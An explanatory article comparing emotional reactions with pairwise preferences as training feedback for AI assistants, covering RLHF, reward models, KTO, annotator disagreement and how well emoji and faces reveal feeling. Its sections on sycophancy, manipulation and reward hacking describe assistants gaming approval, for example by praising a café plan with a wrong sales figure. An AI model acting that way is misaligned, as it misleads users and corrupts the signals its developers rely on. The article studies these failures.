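# Emotional reactions versus pairwise preferences as feedback for training AI assistants

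## What kinds of human feedback can train an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text a fragment at a time after training on very large amounts of existing text. This training teaches a model to continue a document, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Companies therefore train the model further, partly on human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they rated well.

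Human feedback is usually a pairwise preference, a label marking which of two answers to the same prompt a person prefers. Many products also collect binary labels, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Both are quick to give but leave out most of what the person thought. A richer alternative is to record people's emotional reactions, through emoji, wording, voice or facial expressions, and to keep several emotions separate instead of combining them into one verdict.

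### From a judgment to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked, into a model called InstructGPT. Much later work builds on this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators to judge answers under written guidelines. The annotators first wrote good answers themselves, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these answers.

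For each of about 33,000 prompts, the model then produced several answers, and an annotator ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a single ranking gave many pairwise preferences.

People cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to judge answers in their place. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones, using a formula that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose labels had not been used in training, the models picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the annotators agreed with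 each other.

In the last stage the assistant receives a fresh prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What the algorithm maximises is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved since this stage began, and β is a number the developers choose. A small β lets the score dominate. The penalty is there because the reward model has only ever seen judgments of a certain range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range.

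The method produced an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) whose answers annotators preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes current recipes as longer, with many rounds of training and a large share now spent on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Some methods also skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Human judgment matters most where no answer key exists, as with tone, personal advice or the merits of a business idea. In those cases, developers have to decide which signals to reward and how heavily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals the company considers, and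 adds that each "has its quirks".

### What form the feedback takes

A pairwise preference is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly kept only which answer was preferred when training the reward model. A binary label, by contrast, rates a single answer without comparing it to another.

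A multi-attribute rating scores one answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. A written comment ("the argument lacks evidence") can identify what needs fixing, but a person or program has to interpret it before it can serve as a reward.

An emotional reaction is an outward sign of how someone feels about an answer, such as a clicked heart, an exasperated next message, a sigh, or a frown. Developers could score it on several emotions at once to get a reaction vector, a list of numbers with one entry per emotion or quality. A reaction vector has the same format as a multi-attribute rating, but it describes the reader rather than the answer. A second person can check a low accuracy rating against the answer, but cannot tell from the answer alone whether a reader's irritation was deserved.

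The reaction is also different from the felt emotion, which is what the person feels. Polite people thank assistants that have failed them, and a curt message may have more to do with a bad morning than with the assistant's answer. How closely a reaction matches the felt emotion is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the kind of reaction.

How much detailed feedback adds to a plain preference depends on what one wants to learn from it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, analysed a public dataset in which annotators had given preferences, strength scores and written reasons for the same pairs of answers. The preferences carried most of the information needed to recover the majority's choice, and the scores and reasons added only a little. The test's design partly explains this result, because the majority's choice was itself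 a preference and each annotator's own vote counted towards it. The written reasons did help to predict how strongly an annotator preferred an answer. The survey also notes that developers often discard the extra detail by averaging several scores into a single reward.

### Who gives it, and whether anyone asked

Annotators judge answers to questions that other people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that an annotator reading only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they also have a stake in the answer and may not want to hear criticism when it concerns their own work. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should be allowed to judge answers to their own prompts, since separating the two roles might guard against flattery.

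Feedback also differs in whether anyone requested it. Annotators give feedback when asked. Users can click a thumb icon at any time or ignore it, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that these optional clicks tend to reflect very good or very bad experiences. People also give off signals without meaning to instruct anyone, as in the paper's example of a person grimacing while a household robot cleans the room badly.

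Emotional reactions can be deliberate, like clicking a heart, or unintended, like most sighs, and the difference affects how to read them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes deliberate feedback as the easiest to learn from and unintended signals as far more plentiful. It also relays an argument that people behave differently when they are trying to teach.

Asking users for ratings can disrupt what they are doing, which gives developers a practical reason to want the plentiful feedback already present in conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) makes this point and looks for such feedback in logs of real conversations. Using the content of users' follow-up messages, and not just whether these were positive or negative, improved a model on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

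Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected messages in which users rephrased a request, corrected the model or asked it to clarify, and had models revise the faulty answer with and without seeing the message. In real conversations, seeing the message raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures are rough, because another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments on the real conversations matched human ones only weakly. The experiment also tested repairing one answer, not training an assistant. Many complaints do not generalise, either. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. Fewer than half of the messages passed a filter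 for advice that would apply to everyone asking the same question.

Observed reactions need interpreting before they can become scores, and much of the difficulty is deciding when to give no score. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's reaction and first decides whether it is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, and thanks for the assistant's effort do not qualify. Only a clear verdict receives a score, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right.

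### One plan, two answers

In an invented example, a user who plans to open a café shares the business plan with an assistant. The plan projects annual sales of $1.44 million, based on 120 coffees a day at $4 each, 300 days a year. The correct figure is $144,000, which is less than the $180,000 budgeted for rent and wages. Answer A points out the error and explains that the café would lose $36,000 a year. Answer B calls the plan thorough and inspiring and suggests a name for the loyalty card.

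The table gives made-up examples of what each kind of feedback might record. Each number in a reaction vector ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (strong).

| Feedback | Answer A (points out the error) | Answer B (praises the plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label from an annotator who checks the sum | preferred | rejected |
| Pairwise label from the user, who has not checked it | rejected | preferred |
| Thumb from the user | down | up |
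| Reaction vector from the user: delight, trust, confusion, irritation | 0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.0, 0.0 |

The two pairwise labels contradict each other, and neither records a reason. The user would have given answer A the same thumbs down if it had been rude or wrong. The reaction vector gives more information because it records both irritation and trust, which is roughly how people react to unwelcome news from a competent source. A wrong answer might have produced the irritation without the trust.

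Training, however, requires a single score. If the developers add delight and trust and subtract confusion and irritation, answer A scores −0.1 and answer B scores 1.5, so the assistant learns to praise. If they count only trust, answer A scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. The same user reactions can therefore favor either answer depending on the weights, which the developers have to choose without knowing which plans contain errors.

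### What can go wrong

Answer B is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy or scrutiny or leaves out a needed correction. A kind answer that also corrected the sales figure would not count. This definition is wider than the common one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) summarises as matching the user's beliefs rather than the truth. The wider definition suits the café example better because answer B can be sycophantic without saying anything false about the sum, simply by not addressing it.

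Manipulation goes further, influencing a user's beliefs, feelings or choices to get better feedback, by means that work against the user's interests. An assistant would be manipulating the café's owner if it told them to stop listening to cautious friends and got warmer reactions as a result. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises concealment, defining manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Attempts at manipulation can also fail, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs or behaviour change.

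Reward hacking is the general problem of raising a measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the substitute used in training. The two tend to rise together early in training, but under stronger optimisation they can diverge, and the assistant then gets better at producing whatever raises the score. When the score comes from people's approval, the assistant can raise it through sycophancy or manipulation.

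### The question at issue

Does a richer emotional signal describe what helps people better than a bare preference does, or does it give the assistant more to exploit?

The hopeful answer rests on cases like the café, where the vector separates two things that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines. But the example assumes that the user trusts the answer that found the mistake. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Naveed and Fain gave one model several sets of instructions and had nearly 400 people either discuss policy questions with a version of it or get its comments on emails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy above agreement was right 82% of the time, against 60% for the model with no special instructions. Participants nonetheless found it less respectful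 and less satisfying than the other versions, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. They rated the openly sycophantic versions no higher than the uninstructed one. The study did not test whether people resent a correction they badly need, since the policy questions had no established correct answers and the emails came out equally good whichever version had helped.

When asked what they want, however, people favor truthfulness, which was the value named most often in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite. If reactions in the moment reward something else, adding more of them to the score will not bring it closer to what people say they want. Even *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which reports success in using heart reactions as a reward, cautions that a score based only on hearts would give too much weight to positive tone. For emotional feedback to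 do better than a preference label, at least one of the recorded emotions has to track how much the user actually benefits, and keep doing so after an assistant has been trained to produce that emotion. In the café example, the owner benefits by not signing a lease, and the reaction that would show this may come weeks after the conversation ends.

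## What does a preference label record, and what does it leave out?

A single pairwise label leaves out most of what the person thought, but a large set of labels reveals more. How much more depends on who made the choices and on the formula that turns them into scores.

### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and predicts that

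P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when the gap is 3.

To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until the choices people actually made look as probable as possible. For each comparison they calculate

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

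and training lowers the average loss. A reward model that puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead has a loss of 0.13 on that comparison. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability is also 65%, which requires a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, between the two scores. If 90% preferred A, the gap would be about 2.2. The scores therefore measure how consistently people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes the 65% directly. The reward model must estimate it from choices between similar answers.

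### What a single label leaves out

A preference label answers one yes-or-no question, so it holds at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It holds less when the choice is more predictable, averaging about 0.93 bits when 65% of people prefer the same response and about 0.29 bits when 95% do.

The label also leaves out the reason for the preference. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste all end up in a single number. A reward model can then credit the wrong quality. For instance, longer answers tend to be more helpful, so it may learn to reward length itself. In *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason to have annotators rate several qualities separately.

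A preference label also leaves out strength of feeling, and consistent choices across people are a poor substitute for it. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same large gap in score.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from which answer won can fully make up for the missing information about how much each preference matters. Their argument requires only two prompts, such as a medical question and a request for a letter. Suppose one assistant gives better medical advice and another writes better letters. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the letter. Because their labels are identical, any method that learns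 from the labels alone must give them the same assistant, so one developer gets the assistant that suits them less.

To measure how strongly people preferred one answer over another, the researchers asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 amounts, and the annotators reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In a small test with two assistants that differed on three prompts, training on the amounts picked the annotators' overall favorite 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

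A full training run gave more mixed results. The two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%, barely better than chance. Training on amounts did better on comparisons where annotators had named large sums (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse where the answers differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%). Asking how strongly annotators preferred an answer seems to have shifted accuracy towards the comparisons that mattered more, without making the assistant better at predicting choices overall. The payments were also hypothetical.

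Finally, a comparison does not record how good either answer is. If a developer adds 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt, the formula predicts the same choices. Two terrible answers can therefore have the same scores as two excellent ones, and Wang and colleagues note that a score of 4 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer than a score of 2 on another. A reward model can still rank answers to the same prompt, but a developer cannot tell from the scores whether the top answer was good enough to show users.

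Some annotators can report that both answers are bad. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings, let annotators mark that neither answer was valid. It left those judgments out of the training data because the Bradley-Terry loss cannot represent them.

Another way to recover a level is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that these comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, in experiments where an existing reward model supplied the true scores. It is less clear how well people would make them, since they would have to decide, for example, whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

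### What happens when people disagree

Developers normally train one reward model on the pooled labels of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Answer A explains the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Answer B covers something else instead.

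Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 students from richer families prefer B by 1 point each, and 40 from poorer families prefer A by 5 points each. Answer A is better by 1.4 points on average. But students choose B in 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B 0.41 higher, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues would call the students' incomes hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's mood or reading of the guidelines would also count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which takes the share of voters who prefer a candidate to each rival and averages those shares to get the candidate's score.

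The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose we add an answer C, and the 60 richer students rank the answers B, A, C while the 40 poorer students rank them A, C, B. B still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But A beats C by 100 to 0, so A gets the highest score, winning 70% of its comparisons to B's 60%. The outcome therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset. It also depends on whether the students answer honestly, because the richer students could put B back on top by pretending to like A least.

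This proof assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer, even if they hardly care. But someone with a mild preference may well pick the other answer, in which case the totals partly reflect strength of feeling. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) allows for this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry formula. If we treat the invented points as gaps in that formula, the richer students choose B 73% of the time and the poorer ones choose A 99% of the time. A now wins 56% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant.

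The correction is limited because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time. If the richer students preferred B by 2 points, they would choose it 88% of the time. A would then win only 47% of comparisons, even if the grant were worth 50 points to each poorer student.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average satisfaction can be lost when each person contributes one comparison. If people who find one answer perfect and the other worthless choose the perfect one 99.3% of the time, then for any training method there is some mix of users for whom it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average satisfaction. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee, particularly when it penalizes moving away from the starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a contest between two versions of the assistant, comes close to the best possible guarantee. These are worst-case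 results and do not measure how much satisfaction is lost with ordinary datasets.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Recording how strongly each person reacts would supply the weights that the grant example lacks, but it would also give more influence to whoever reacts most strongly, whether or not they have the most at stake.

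Their own, more modest remedy is distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. The researchers trained models on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. A version that predicted a range, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so in 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

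The method detects disagreement but doesn't measure how much each side stands to gain or lose. The same paper proves that developers cannot in general determine which answer is best on average from comparisons with hidden context, no matter how many they collect.

### Learning from thumbs

Collecting a pairwise preference requires generating two answers and persuading the user to read both, while a thumbs up or down requires only the answer already on the screen.

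Thumbs ratings can also show that a user found both answers bad, which a pairwise comparison leaves out. They still don't record why the user liked or disliked an answer, or how strongly, and users differ on what deserves a thumbs up.

The Bradley-Terry loss requires pairs, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need a different method. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It draws on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

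KTO has no separate reward model. For each answer it calculates

r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the answers the assistant currently writes. This average is the same distance from the starting model that RLHF penalises. KTO then gives each labelled answer a value:

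thumbs up: value = w(up) × σ(β(r − z))

thumbs down: value = w(down) × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the same S-shaped curve as in Bradley-Terry. The parameter β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the developers choose the two weights. Training raises the average value.

If the assistant makes a liked answer more probable through a crude change that shifts all its answers, the reference point z rises along with r, so the value does not improve. To improve it, the assistant has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers from the rest.

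The separate weights let developers treat good and bad examples differently. Despite the method's origins, both weights are 1 by default, so losses do not count for more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues mainly use the weights to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, they would make each thumbs up count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs down. For a task such as preventing abusive language, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight.

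In their experiments on assistants with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs without a reward model. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. Later work has applied KTO to other kinds of model. For example, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that do not write text strictly from left to right.

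Less informative labels can work as well as pairs partly because the S-curve is flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores examples that look far too good or far too bad for their label. Many of these are mistakes, though some are hard cases worth learning from. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons and KTO to do better on noisy ones. KTO does not solve the problem of pooling, because at its default settings it resolves contradictions in favour of the majority.

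The researchers also took their thumbs up and thumbs down from existing comparisons rather than from a real product, counting the chosen answer as a thumbs up and the rejected one as a thumbs down. In some runs they kept only one answer per prompt, so the data no longer contained pairs, but the labels still came from annotators who had judged every answer they were shown.

Another problem with thumbs ratings from real users, as Metz and colleagues warned, is that they come mostly from very good or very bad experiences. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users, and that 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others rate it. The product records 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, a 29% approval rate for an answer that satisfied 80% of users. KTO's weights can rebalance the totals, but they cannot show which users stayed silent or what they thought.

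### The case for comparisons

Comparisons are popular despite all they leave out, partly because they take little effort. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes telling a good answer from a bad one as far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. Comparisons also avoid the need for a shared scale. One annotator's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, but both can say which of two answers is better.

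Annotators can also follow instructions, which gives paid comparisons an advantage over thumbs and spontaneous reactions. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared answers to over 40,000 prompts. The guidelines encouraged them to check claims on the internet and barred them from using language models. Those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. An annotator following these rules would probably multiply out the café's sales. Even then, annotators may still favour answers that agree with the user.

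Even careful annotators often disagree. HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw comparisons, in which annotators also marked how much better the winner was. The project's initial ratings of helpfulness, on a five-point scale, had reached 0.47, and ratings of coherence only 0.17. Annotators thus agreed hardly more when comparing answers than when rating their helpfulness, at least when the comparison included how strong the preference was.

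The published datasets look much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but much of the improvement comes from filtering. Three to five annotators judge each pair. The researchers keep the three judgments closest to one another and drop pairs where those three still differ widely.

Filtering removes careless judgments, but it can also remove those of a minority. Suppose three annotators find B slightly better (+1 each) and two find A much better (−3 each). The average of all five is −0.6, in favour of A. The filter keeps only the three matching judgments, so the label records that B is slightly better. The result is the same as in the grant example, but here the annotators reported how strongly they felt and the filter discarded that information.

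*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3 data and finds that a simple predictor based on the text of two answers accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how much annotators disagree about them. The rest could reflect differences between the annotators, chance, or features of the text that the predictor missed.

### Comparisons against ratings

HelpSteer2-Preference has both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers, so it also allows a direct test of which format trains the better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on each format and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

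| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Comparisons with written reasons | 88.1 |

Ratings and comparisons performed nearly equally well once the comparisons recorded how strongly annotators preferred an answer, and combining the two worked slightly better than either alone. Each format seems to record some information that the other misses. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

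More detail did not always help. Five ratings did slightly worse than one. A model that learned only to name the winner scored 90.0, and a model of the same design that learned to write out reasons first scored lower.

These gaps are small, and by 2025 the same team considered RewardBench no longer relevant for judging leading reward models, because the best ones scored above 95% and the formatting in some tasks revealed the answer. Wang and colleagues switched to harder tests for HelpSteer3-Preference but used them to compare datasets, so the results don't show which feedback format works better. Outside evidence is scarce because companies rarely publish the human judgments used to train their assistants. As of 2026, Lambert lists the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public collections of such judgments.

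The five ratings may have added so little partly because they were not five separate measurements. HelpSteer2 reports a correlation of 0.94 between ratings of helpfulness and correctness, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it added information, but not about which answer was better. For a reaction vector to add more, its entries must vary independently of one another, and at least some of that variation must reflect how good the answer was.

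## What does an emotional reaction record, and how reliably?

How many entries a reaction vector needs depends partly on how many distinct emotions there are, and psychologists disagree about that.

### Ways of describing emotion

One influential account describes feelings using only two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person feels). Delight is pleasant and activated, while boredom is unpleasant and sluggish. A developer who recorded only valence would have something close to a thumbs up or down with finer gradations.

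Other accounts treat emotions as separate categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner later argued for 27, after showing people 2,185 short videos and asking which of 34 emotions they felt.

A different team used the same videos and found only three dimensions, which were valence, arousal and one it called generalizability. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, attribute much of the difference to method. Cowen and Keltner asked people to choose categories, then kept every dimension they could detect reliably, however little of the variation it explained. The other team, which included two of Lin's co-authors, collected ratings on 28 scales and kept the few dimensions that explained most of the variation. Lin and colleagues consider both approaches defensible.

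A reaction vector with the smaller number of entries could miss rare feelings that matter a great deal, even though a few entries would capture most of the differences between reactions. If one user in 200 feels deceived by an answer, an entry for feeling deceived would explain almost none of the overall variation, but a developer would badly want to know about that user.

### What a reaction can tell a developer to fix

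Appraisal theory classifies emotions by what causes them. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises the theory's central idea as being that an emotion arises when a person judges, consciously or not, that an event bears on a goal. The emotion is positive if the event advances the goal and negative if it gets in the way. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, people also assess what the event will lead to, whether they can cope with it, and whether it fits their values and self-image.

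The same event can therefore produce different emotions. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of a traffic jam, which angers a driver who has to arrive on time but hardly bothers one in no rush.

This theory is the best argument for collecting emotional reactions. If an emotion reflects how an answer affected the user's goal, the kind of emotion is a clue to what needs fixing. *The Confrustion Constellation*, which reviews research on learning, links confusion to a mismatch between what people know and what they encounter, and frustration to an obstacle between them and a goal. Two café owners might both click thumbs down for different reasons. One is confused by an answer about profit margins and may need the term explained. The other, who asked for a spreadsheet and got an essay, is more likely to be irritated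 and needs the spreadsheet.

Some tutoring software already responds to students' emotions. *Automatic modeling of student characteristics with interaction and physiological data* describes a system that used sensors to recognise engagement, frustration and boredom, and adjusted the lesson accordingly. Students were more engaged and less bored than in the control sessions. *From disengagement to re-engagement* reports that systems combining signals from the face, voice, body and software have raised learning by up to 15 percentage points over tutoring that does not adapt. These systems use emotions to decide what to do next, which is a more modest use than making them the score that training maximises.

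The same emotional reaction can have opposite causes. In *Puzzle-Solving Activity as an Indicator of Epistemic Confusion*, participants reported their two strongest emotions every minute. They tended to be confused by a new puzzle until they found a way to solve it, then engaged, and eventually bored, apparently because the puzzle no longer challenged them. An earlier theory had attributed boredom to confusion so severe that it led to frustration and then to giving up. A bored user might therefore need something harder or something easier. Since confusion often came before success, a reward that always penalised confusion would discourage an assistant from teaching anything difficult.

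### Emoji on Telegram

A reaction is useful for diagnosis only if the outward sign reveals the feeling. Emoji are among the easiest signs to collect, and Tardelli, Alvisi and colleagues (2026) studied them on a large scale in *Emoji Reactions on Telegram*.

Telegram is a messaging app where readers can add public emoji reactions to a post. The researchers gathered posts from 2024 in English-language cryptocurrency channels and kept the 647,879 that had at least one standard emoji reaction. Automatic classifiers labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative and identified its main emotion.

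The researchers scored the reactions using a published list that rates each emoji −1, 0 or +1. They averaged the ratings of each post's reactions and counted an average of 0.2 or more as positive, and −0.2 or less as negative. A post could therefore count as positively received when 40% of its reactions were negative, because six positive emoji and four negative ones average 0.2.

The tone of a post made little difference to the reactions it received. Over 84% of negative and neutral posts received positive reactions overall, and fewer than 0.3% of negative posts received negative reactions.

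Tardelli and colleagues then had a language model assign an emotion to each emoji. To find which emotions were causing the mismatch, they removed one at a time and checked whether the remaining reactions fitted the post better. Removing joy improved the fit for 6% of posts, compared with 1.3% for sadness. They found that the "joy" emoji also covered agreement, gratitude, love and celebration, and they suggest that a heart under a sad post can mean "I'm here for you".

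However, the study compared emoji with the tone of the post and did not ask readers what they felt. Someone who reads that a rival currency has collapsed may click a laughing face because they are amused. Channel administrators can also limit readers to a mostly positive set of emoji, and the researchers did not check their classifiers against human judgments of these posts. The results are strong evidence against using emoji to label a post's emotion, but weaker evidence that readers clicked emoji that didn't match their feelings.

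A private conversation with an assistant has no audience, which removes some of the social reasons for clicking a heart, but people can still click one out of gratitude. The café owner might give answer A a heart as thanks for catching the mistake, or give answer B a heart for the compliment, and the two hearts would look identical.

### Reading faces

Faces are harder to control than emoji, so they might seem better evidence of feeling. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that each of the six basic emotions has its own facial expression. They distinguish reliability (how consistently people make the expected face when they feel the emotion) from specificity (how rarely they make it when they don't).

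Facial expressions are only weakly reliable signs of emotion. Barrett and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 47 studies in which the expected facial expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. The intensity of the expression correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion.

Most studies did not report specificity, although it largely determines what an observer can conclude. Suppose 10% of answers anger the user, and that users scowl at 25% of the answers that anger them and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, users would scowl at 25 that angered them and 45 that didn't, so a scowl would indicate anger only 36% of the time. If users scowled at 1% of the other answers instead of 5%, a scowl would indicate anger 74% of the time.

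A smile can also be an unreliable sign of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that researchers have long regarded as a sign of real happiness, one that also wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. Actors' expressions are not much more consistent. In posed photographs of 13 kinds of emotion, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found moderately reliable and specific expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

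Researchers also lack an independent measure of felt emotion to compare facial expressions with. Barrett and colleagues point out that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that brain activity patterns linked to an emotion in one study tend not to reappear in other studies. Most experiments therefore compare facial expressions with what participants report feeling, or with what the experimenter assumes they feel.

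Psychologists disagree about whether emotions reliably produce the expected facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their complete predicted expressions, or 0.23 when partial expressions were included. The intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the basic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis, noting that the association is larger than 76% of the average effects reported in personality and social psychology.

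The two sides disagree mainly about how to use the correlation. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence facial expressions, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation in intensity, so an expression is a poor guide to what one person felt about one answer.

Cowen and three colleagues raised a different objection in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published alongside the review by Barrett and colleagues. They argued that testing six emotions against six stereotyped faces does not show how much faces reveal in general. They wrote that people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them in blends, using the body and voice as well as the face.

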